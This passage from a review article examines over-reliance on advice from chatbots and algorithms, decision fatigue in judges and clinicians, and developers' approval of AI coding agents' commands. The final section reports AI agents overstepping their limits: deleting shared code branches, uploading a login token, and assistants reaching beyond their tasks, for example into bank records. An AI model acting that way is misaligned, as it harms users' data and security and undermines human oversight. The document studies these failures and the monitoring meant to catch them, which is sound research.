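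The physicians received both parts together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. It also cannot show how much of the harm from wrong advice the nudge removed, because no group received error-free advice. The 7.6-point gain cannot be reliably compared with the 14-point loss in the first trial, which used an older model.

### Lay people stop saying "I don't know"

Physicians in these trials had to produce a diagnosis. In everyday life, people can often decline to answer, and a chatbot may also affect whether they do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could leave any answer blank or write that they did not know.

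The researchers chose details that people rarely describe in writing, so that a language model would have little to learn from and would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people could ask the live model the question, while in the later ones they saw answers it had given earlier.

The fourth experiment, with 843 people, shows the main results. Only some participants could request the AI's answer. The researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". Every question came with a reminder of these terms. The last column below is the remainder after the other two.

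| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The other experiments had similar results. Without payment, between 17% and 44% of answers were "I don't know" when people had no AI, and between 1% and 6% when they had it. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, the share of right answers without payment fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when people had AI. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

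The number of right answers fell by about two-thirds, so people cannot have used the AI only where they had no idea themselves. That would have turned "I don't know" into wrong answers but left their right answers unchanged. Because chance decided who had the AI, at least 18 in every 100 answers must have been ones that people would have got right alone but did not get right with the AI. These correspond to negative consultations, though nobody recorded a first answer.

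The loss of "I don't know" could have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. When the researchers put the same questions to three stronger chatbots, all three failed to identify the car a character drives in an Italian comedy but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to those chatbots had reason to expect a good answer. The experiments measure how much harm a chatbot can do when it fails without warning. They do not show that people were foolish to trust it, or what would happen to "I don't know" with a chatbot that is usually right.

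It is also unclear why people with the AI said "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the confidence people need before they feel they know enough to reply. But the AI also made people more confident, which alone would reduce "I don't know" answers even if the required level stayed the same. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. Paid participants with the AI were 74% sure on average, so most of them were right to answer, given what they believed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether people with AI are more willing to answer than equally confident people without it.

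If anything, the people without AI ignored the rule. In the same experiment, paid participants without AI answered 79% of the questions, even though they reported an average confidence of 38.

### What money changed

Payment had only a modest effect. In the fourth experiment, it raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI from 2% to 8%, and the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. It also reduced how often they asked for the AI's answer, from 5.3 times out of six to 4.5. Payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by roughly similar amounts with and without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect.

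The sums were small, but not trivial compared with the basic fee of 30 pence. Under the payment rule, the average person without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions and the average person with AI about 36 cents, while anyone who wrote "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

Participants may also have looked up some answers elsewhere, and the researchers did not record whether they did. If people without AI did this more often, part of the difference in accuracy comes from using a search engine rather than from memory. Payment could likewise have improved accuracy by encouraging people to check other sources, without making them better at recognising a bad answer.

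### Following right and wrong answers

It is almost impossible to check a film detail by thinking. Someone who has forgotten the colour of the turtle can only trust the chatbot, look elsewhere or give up. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that people can check by thinking. Puzzles of this type have a tempting wrong answer, but a little work gives the right one. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

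In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT in the survey. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its answer, when they consulted it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
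| Accuracy, including those who did not consult it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People working alone got 45.8% right. Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the machine's answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still directing the work.

The chatbot misled people less often than the figure of 79.8% suggests, because many of them would have given its wrong answers anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, and people had consulted the chatbot in 52.8% of those cases. If the advice affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. So in roughly a third of the cases in which people followed a wrong answer, they seem to have been right without it. In most of the others, they would probably have been wrong alone.

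For the same reason, a chatbot that was right about half the time did not lower people's accuracy overall. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is 51%, about five points better than people managed alone. If people followed a worse chatbot just as readily, it would lower their accuracy only when it was right less than about 36% of the time.

Confidence rose from 65% to 77%, more than this small gain could justify, and it did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. This is better evidence of poor judgement than the rate at which participants followed ChatGPT, because they could have found the errors with some arithmetic. But the experiment did not record how people reached their answers. Someone who worked on the puzzle, reached the tempting answer and then saw ChatGPT agree would count as having followed it, even though they had not surrendered their judgement.

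People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Only the link with trust appeared again in the second experiment, which tested a 30-second time limit. The limit did not make people follow the chatbot more. They followed its wrong answers about equally often with the limit (72%) and without it (75%), and its right answers somewhat less often with the limit (67%) than without it (80%).

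In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told people immediately whether they had been right. People rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, up from 20.0%. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they had become better at telling the two apart. This is unusual, since the interfaces described earlier that made people think first seem to have reduced the use of good advice along with bad.

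Even so, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. With the incentives, their accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, and from 42.4% to 64.2% on a puzzle without the chatbot. Wrong advice left people 19 points below their unaided accuracy with the incentives, compared with 12 points without them. This difference may be chance, because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. Still, much of the improvement came from trying harder at the puzzles, so it should not all be credited to better use of advice.

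Incentives had a larger effect here than in the film experiments, perhaps because participants also received feedback. A person who learns at once that the chatbot was wrong has a reason to check its next answer, whereas Marcoccia's participants had only money as an incentive. It may also have helped that participants could check the puzzle answers. Neither explanation has been properly tested, because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback and the two teams used different tasks.

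### What is new about chatbots

A cockpit aid reported a fire without giving reasons, whereas a chatbot explains its answer. The experiments above do not test whether fluent explanations make people rely on a chatbot more, because the researchers varied whether the advice was right or whether people had it, but not how well it was written. A direct test would present the same wrong answer without an explanation, with a fluent one and with a hesitant one.

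*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, offers some indirect evidence. It describes research in which a language model's explanations influenced lay people more than clinicians. Clinicians tended to use an explanation to check their own reasoning, while lay people were more likely to adopt it as their own. But clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a judgement, and most strongly when it came with an explanation. This contrasts with the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which order had no clear overall effect on clinicians.

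Lay readers may also be unable to recognise a poor answer. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* reports that people rated inaccurate AI answers to medical questions about as highly as answers from a doctor. This could be because the AI answers were well written or because the readers lacked medical knowledge.

Chatbots also accept questions on many subjects. A pharmacist who sees hundreds of drug-interaction alerts can learn how often they are wrong, because the alerts all do the same job. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, a contract and a film has no such record for any of them, and a good answer about one is weak evidence that the others will be good. The film experiments show the risk, since people could not tell that they had reached a subject the model knew almost nothing about. People might rely less on a chatbot that answered only one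 kind of question, but that is a guess.

A chatbot can also make more kinds of error than an alert, which is either right or wrong. It can name the correct disease but support it with a false finding or recommend the wrong next test. The scoring in the physicians' trials covered both kinds of error, which a count of correct diagnoses would have missed.

The last difference is that people usually choose to consult a chatbot. The evidence does not suggest that having to ask makes people ask only when they need help or treat the reply with care. Most of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and unpaid participants in the film experiments requested its answer to about nine questions in ten. In Marcoccia and colleagues' fifth experiment, which showed the AI's answer automatically, the share of "I don't know" responses fell to 1% without payment and 7% with it, almost the same as when people had to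 ask (2% and 8%). These were separate experiments, so the comparison is not randomised, but it gives no sign that having to ask protects people.

When people choose whether to consult a chatbot, those who do may be less able, less interested or more trusting than those who don't, so a difference between the two groups is not necessarily caused by the chatbot. Comparing people who were randomly given right or wrong answers avoids this problem.

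Almost all of this evidence comes from invented cases and quizzes with an unusually high rate of error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. If physicians had been copying its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians without it. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether physicians copied the chatbot's errors. The comparison cannot detect copying where the chatbot's assessment matches what the physician would have written anyway, and copying a few wrong assessments among many right ones would hardly change the notes as a whole.

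## Parole judges and telephone nurses: is there decision fatigue?

Judges, nurses and doctors often make dozens of similar decisions in a day. Decision fatigue is the proposed decline in the quality of people's decisions after they have made many in a row. If it exists, someone checking a tool's output may catch fewer errors later in a long run of cases. The idea grew out of research on "ego depletion", the theory that self-control draws on a limited mental resource. The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings, where the judges had no algorithm to advise them.

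### Parole rulings before and after a meal

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Most of the prisoners requested parole, and the rest requested a change in their conditions, such as removal of a tracking device. Each judge heard 14 to 35 requests a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided the day into three sessions.

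The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end. The share returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges granted more requests at the beginning of a session than at the end. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous prison terms and access to a rehabilitation programme.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges prefer to refuse because it is easier and leaves things as they are. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2, and written rulings that granted a request were almost twice as long. The number of cases heard predicted refusals better than the minutes elapsed, which hints that making decisions is more tiring than the passage of time. But the two rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. The data also cannot separate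 the effects of food, rest and a better mood. The study did not assess whether the judges were right to refuse.

### Two objections

The comparison is fair only if the cases of prisoners who appeared late in a session were as strong as those of prisoners who appeared early. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order usually depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, the lawyers could not watch the earlier hearings, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case.

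Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this after obtaining records of another 227 decisions and interviewing people who took part in the hearings, including a judge and three lawyers. According to Glöckner's summary of their findings in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), boards may try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. These prisoners are less likely to get parole, so the success rate would fall during a session even if the judge never tired. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained when they adjusted for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it was as steep as before.

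Glöckner's objection applies even if the cases arrive in random order. A judge who wants to stop for lunch at noon will avoid starting a long case at five to twelve. Successful requests take longer, so the cases that the judge postpones are more likely to succeed. The judge only has to estimate how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, without guessing its outcome.

Suppose a perfectly consistent judge would grant 36 of 100 possible next cases, the same share as in the real data. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain before the break, 12% of the cases the judge would grant are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of those the judge would refuse.

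| Cases (rounded) | Would grant | Would refuse | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible next cases | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| Short enough to hear before the break | 4 | 29 | 13% |
| Too long, so first after the break | 32 | 35 | 48% |

The judge hears the next case at once if it is short, but leaves it for the start of the next session if it is long. Short cases have a 13% chance of success and long ones 48%, so the success rate falls before the break and jumps after it, even though the judge applies the same standard to every prisoner.

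When Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in this way, the decline looked much like the real one but started at about 45% instead of 65%. Planning also does not easily explain why judges were so generous at the start of the day, since they probably seldom held a case over from the day before. To plan, judges would also need some idea of how long the next case would take. Without that, the simulated rate fell by only about 15 percentage points. That fall arose because Danziger's team left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph, and because similar rulings tend to follow one another.

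Glöckner concluded that these effects could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points. Fatigue may explain some of the rest, but other evidence suggests its effect is small. The original drop is equivalent to almost two standard deviations, but when 23 laboratories tried to reproduce ego depletion with 2,142 people, they found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) includes a study of 39,157 court cases in which the time of the hearing had small and inconsistent effects on decisions about release before trial.

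### Tired and fresh nurses at the same hour

A better test would compare tired and fresh people handling the same kind of case at the same time of day. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) used data that met these conditions, from 1177, a Swedish telephone service where nurses give medical advice. A journal accepted the hypotheses and planned analysis before the researchers had access to the data. This matters because researchers can explain almost any trend as fatigue once they have seen it.

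The data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. After hearing the problem, the nurse rated how urgently the caller needed to see someone, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". Calls reached the nurses in an effectively random order, so tired nurses did not get easier cases. When the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped in the early afternoon, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Most nurses worked both kinds of shift, so the two groups probably did not differ much in other ways.

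Andersson and colleagues also compared the calls nurses took just before a break of 8 to 40 minutes with those they took just after it. The comparison included only breaks with at least five calls in quick succession on each side. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would gather less information and so rely more on habit, choosing the urgency rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending someone to a doctor is the safe choice when the nurse has not ruled out a serious illness.

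| Predicted effect of fatigue | Late in shift compared with early | Before a break compared with after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's usual rating more likely (odds ratio, where 1 means no difference) | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |
| Higher urgency (standard deviations, where 0 means no difference) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true values. None of the four results supports decision fatigue, and both differences around breaks were the opposite of what decision fatigue would cause.

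The researchers also calculated that each result was at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. But their calculation allowed for differences of several levels on the five-level scale, so even a small real effect could have counted as evidence of no effect. The intervals are more informative because they rule out a large effect, though nurses may have rated calls as slightly more urgent late in their shift, by up to about a seventh of one level. Each of the four tests also used only about 2,800 to 9,600 ratings, far fewer than the total number of calls.

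In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19% at 6 p.m. and 21% at midnight. A likely explanation is that people with different problems call at different hours, partly because clinics close in the evening. A researcher who looked only at the time of day could easily attribute the rise to fatigue. Comparing nurses who took calls at the same hour avoids this problem.

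The study measured whether ratings changed, not whether they were correct. A tired nurse who rated some calls too high and others too low could make more mistakes without changing the average rating. The nurses also worked with a program that helped them assess symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady when they were tired. The study had no data on how they used it.

### Prescriptions late in the day

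Several recent studies of doctors did find changes over the working day. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, analysed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian general practitioners. They expected tired doctors to choose the easier option, which means prescribing drugs that patients often ask for, such as antibiotics, and not raising the subject of preventive drugs, such as statins.

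| Drug | Predicted change | Change in the odds of a prescription after 15 more patients |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Rise | +8.7% |
| Opioids | Rise | No clear change |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | Rise | −6.3% |
| Statins | Fall | −21.9% |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fall | −25.0% |

Three of the five predictions held, and the same three held again in data from 2000 to 2003. But the mix of patients may also have changed during the day. The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex, but not for why the patient had come. People with sudden infections may take the last appointments, while older patients who come for routine check-ups may prefer the morning.

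Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) by looking at antibiotics only for patients with upper respiratory infections. In about two million consultations in the Israeli military, they found no consistent trend over the day in these prescriptions or in X-rays for back pain. Both antibiotic results could be right if doctors treat each infection the same way all day but see more infections in the afternoon.

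Other decisions by the military doctors did change during the day. They granted sick leave in 12.4% of consultations at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m., while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. Gutman and colleagues interpret this as fatigue, but they used time of day to measure it, and soldiers who wake up ill may come in the morning. The interpretation also depends on which choice counts as easy. Maier's team assumes it is giving patients what they want, while Gutman's team assumes it is refusing sick leave, because that suits the army.

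Fatigue might also build up over days. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, followed 43 hospital doctors in the United States and looked for possible signs of poor decisions, such as prescribing two drugs that counteract each other. These signs were no more common after many consecutive days of work. They were more common on days when a doctor had more patients, and the odds of at least one rose by about 11% with each extra patient. However, more patients mean more chances for something to go wrong. At least one sign appeared on 23% of days, and doctors typically had 13 patients. If every patient carried the same risk, a fourteenth would raise the odds by about 9% even if the doctor's judgement did not suffer.

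### Fatigue, vigilance, habituation and haste

Even a real decline over a shift could have causes other than decision fatigue. People's attention also fades when they watch for rare events, as Bainbridge observed of operators who monitor machines. They may respond less to a prompt they have seen many times, or rush because they want to go home. Each explanation predicts a different pattern and calls for a different remedy.

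| Explanation | What should make performance worse | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | Many demanding decisions without rest | At the same hour and after the same time at work, people who have made more decisions do worse; rest helps |
| Falling vigilance | A long watch with few events | People miss more rare signals even if they have made almost no decisions |
| Habituation | Seeing the same prompt repeatedly | Responses to that prompt weaken but other decisions do not; a new kind of prompt regains attention |
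| End-of-shift haste | Little time left before going home | Decisions speed up as the finish approaches, however long the person has worked |

Most of the studies above cannot make these distinctions. By the end of a session, a parole judge has made more decisions, worked longer and come closer to lunch. The nurses on the morning shift were more tired and closer to going home, so fatigue and haste could each have changed their ratings. Their calls were only about 17 seconds shorter than those of the afternoon nurses, which suggests little haste. A direct test could compare nurses who had worked the same number of hours but were due to finish at different times.

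A laboratory time limit is a poor substitute for any of these, because it hurries people who may be fully rested. Repeated approval prompts, like those AI agents show software developers, mainly test habituation.

### Alert fatigue

Hospital staff have alert fatigue when they start to ignore software warnings, such as those about drug interactions, after seeing too many. It need not involve tiredness. Choudhury and Saravanan distinguish it from decision fatigue, and their review excluded studies that dealt only with alert fatigue.

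In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that primary care clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when they received more of them, especially repeated ones. They found no evidence that workload itself mattered, or that clinicians responded less to a newly introduced alert over time. This suggests that the problem is the number and repetition of alerts more than doctors' tiredness.

Ignoring alerts can also be a reasonable response to experience. If 95 of the last 100 warnings were false, a doctor has good reason to pay less attention to the next one, though this is dangerous if the few correct warnings concern serious harm. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) cites research suggesting that even a few bad predictions from software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could cause alert fatigue.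 To separate learning from habituation, researchers could compare two kinds of alert that appear equally often but differ in accuracy. Staff who are learning would mainly ignore the less accurate kind, while habituated staff would respond less to both.

### How repeated exposure can distort a trial

If people respond to advice differently as they see more of it, a trial may wrongly estimate a tool's effect in everyday use. Raji and Liu illustrate this with the Dane County trial, in which a single judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases may not build it into a routine, and so may respond to it less than one who sees it every time.

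Suppose a judge would disagree with the tool in 30 of every 100 cases. If every case has a score, the judge follows the tool in 60% of those disagreements, so the tool changes 18 decisions per 100 cases. If only half the cases have a score, the judge follows the tool in 40% of the disagreements where a score appears, so it changes 12 decisions per 100 scored cases. The trial would measure an effect of 12 percentage points, although the effect of full use would be 18.

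The trial could also overstate the effect of showing a score in every case. If a judge can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, each warning could have less influence when every case has a score. Raji and Liu simulated such judges with data from Dane County. In one simulation, the way they divided the scores among judges changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men.

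The researchers who ran the Dane County trial looked for influence from one case to the next and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not detect this problem, because it reshuffled the order of the cases with scores but did not change their overall share. Their argument shows only that the trial could be misleading, because they assumed how simulated judges would react and did not observe real ones.

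*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. It proposes comparing four groups at the same moment. The accuracy figures in this example are invented.

| Experience with the tool | Accuracy after three months |
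|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Receives it today for the first time | 88% |
| Has had it throughout | 84% |
| Had it until today, when it was removed | 77% |

The tool immediately adds eight points (88 − 80), but repeated use takes away four of them (84 − 88), leaving an overall gain of four. Wang and Baiocchi call the second figure the habituation effect. They use the term more broadly than psychologists do, to cover any change from repeated use, including a positive one if people learn to use the tool better. The last row suggests a loss of skill, because people who had relied on the tool do three points worse without it than people who never had it.

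A negative habituation effect could mean that people have begun to follow the tool blindly or that they have begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, and researchers could also compare cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

To measure all four effects, researchers have to give people the tool, or take it away, at different, randomly chosen times. This requires many participants. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulation of growing automation bias, their design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each case did, and almost 3,700 when past exposure had only a weak influence. Few hospitals or courts could run such a trial alone.

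### Do tired people follow algorithms more?

There is very little direct evidence on whether fatigue changes how people use algorithmic advice. None of the field studies in this section recorded both how long people had been working and whether they followed an algorithm's recommendation. The parole and prescribing studies did not examine algorithmic advice, and Andersson's team could not see how the nurses used their program.

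Even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. If tired people choose whatever takes the least effort, the result depends on the design of the tool. A tired radiologist might accept a diagnosis that the software has already filled in, while a tired doctor might ignore a drug warning that can be dismissed with one click. Tired people may also fall back on habit, which could mean trusting the tool or trusting their own usual answer.

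The Swedish telephone service would be a good place to test whether tired nurses rely more on automated advice, provided that its program suggests an urgency level and records it. Researchers could compare how often tired and fresh nurses departed from the suggestion while their shifts overlapped. Experts would also need to judge a sample of the calls, because relying more on the program when tired could be sensible, as it was for the hurried pathologists.

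## Software developers approving the actions of AI agents

A developer describes a task to an AI coding agent, and a language model works through it step by step, reading files, changing code and running commands on the developer's computer. Before a step that could do damage, the agent can pause, show the proposed command and wait for an answer. The developer can approve or reject the command. In many products, the developer can also approve it and turn off further questions about similar commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a session may run to hundreds of steps and that the agent has the same access to files as the person who started it.

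Most of an agent's requests for approval are for harmless actions, such as running a test, but a few are not. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster. A developer who has to approve every step is the last check against such mistakes, and approving a harmful step is a commission error.

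### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated classifier approves or blocks commands, the default for most Claude Code subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

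The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed, or about 5%. If people had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

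The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the command appeared at a random point in the session, part of the decline could arise because people who click quickly get through more requests.

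The experiment has other limits. The testers were working on code that was not their own and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Some may have recognised a dangerous command and approved it because they were in a test environment. Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the results do not show how often the testers or the classifier would block harmless commands.

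### What developers do in practice

Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people rarely object. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because if one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them. The contrast with plans is more informative, since it shows that users do object when they have a reason to. But developers may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which has little to do with safety.

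Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the systems flagged.

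### A study in which people caught more

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and other errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to read bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

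The 34 people who reviewed every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). They also approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they did distinguish between the two. Some of the overreach was mild. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate for overreaching actions falls to 32%. An approval was not necessarily a mistake, because a user may welcome help they did not request.

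Another 35 people first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". This gave weaker protection, and they stopped about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed everything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan's experiment cannot show why they approved so many. (Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.)

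### Why the detection rates differ so much

People stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions in Yan's experiment and 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's, but the experiments differed in almost every way that could affect these rates.

| | Anthropic | Yan, every action reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that should raise concern | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Number of requests | Sometimes more than 50 | 18 |
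| What the reviewer saw | A command | A description in plain language |
| Reviewer's other work | Coding | None |
| Reviewers | Paid professional testers | People outside the software industry |

The length of the session cannot explain most of the gap, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on. The rarity of dangerous requests is a more likely explanation. Yan's participants met an overreaching action every two or three requests, so they had reason to keep looking for more. They had also just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do. Anthropic's testers may never have seen a suspicious request before the dangerous one.

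Plain language probably helped as well, because "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" is easier to judge than a command with the same effect. Yan's participants could also give the requests their full attention, which made a large difference in the 1993 experiment on engine faults. Researchers could measure how much each factor contributes by giving developers the same actions and varying how often they are harmful, how the request describes them and whether the developer has other work to do.

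### Habit, deadlines and unreadable requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (48%) said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

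Deadlines also affect how closely developers check an agent's work. One developer with three hours to deliver described reading nothing, testing whether the result worked and shipping it. In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports, and people may be less careful at work than they say in a questionnaire.

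Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Someone who clicks "allow" 20 times may trust the command, or may just want the interruptions to stop. A program that learns from those clicks could create a permanent rule from approvals given in haste.

Some requests are also very hard to read. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents had misused files or could have done so. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval request showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for both the old word and the new one. Short commands can be just as obscure, because a command that runs a script does not reveal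 what the script does. A developer could read every character and still not know what they were approving. (Public reports overrepresent cases that went wrong, so the counts do not show how common these problems are.)

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices involving agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70% against 43%). This does not show that the knowledge made them careless, because heavy users may hear of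 more incidents and also approve more requests. However, the association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Fatigue, habituation or a sensible response?

Developers often call this problem approval fatigue, but tiredness is only one possible cause, and the evidence for decision fatigue in general is weak. As with hospital alerts, people may instead have become habituated to the requests, or learned that they are nearly always safe. People who have learned this will probably become more careful only if danger becomes more common or more serious. Anthropic's experiment did not separate these three causes, so any of them could explain the fall in its detection rate.

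In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate habituation from justified trust by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers' visible effort declined. But better code could also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no measure of code quality.

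How carefully it makes sense to check a request depends on how long checking takes. Suppose that one request in 500 is harmful, that reading a request properly takes ten seconds and catches 60% of harmful ones, and that a glance takes one second and catches 5%.

| | Careful reading | A glance |
|---|---|---|
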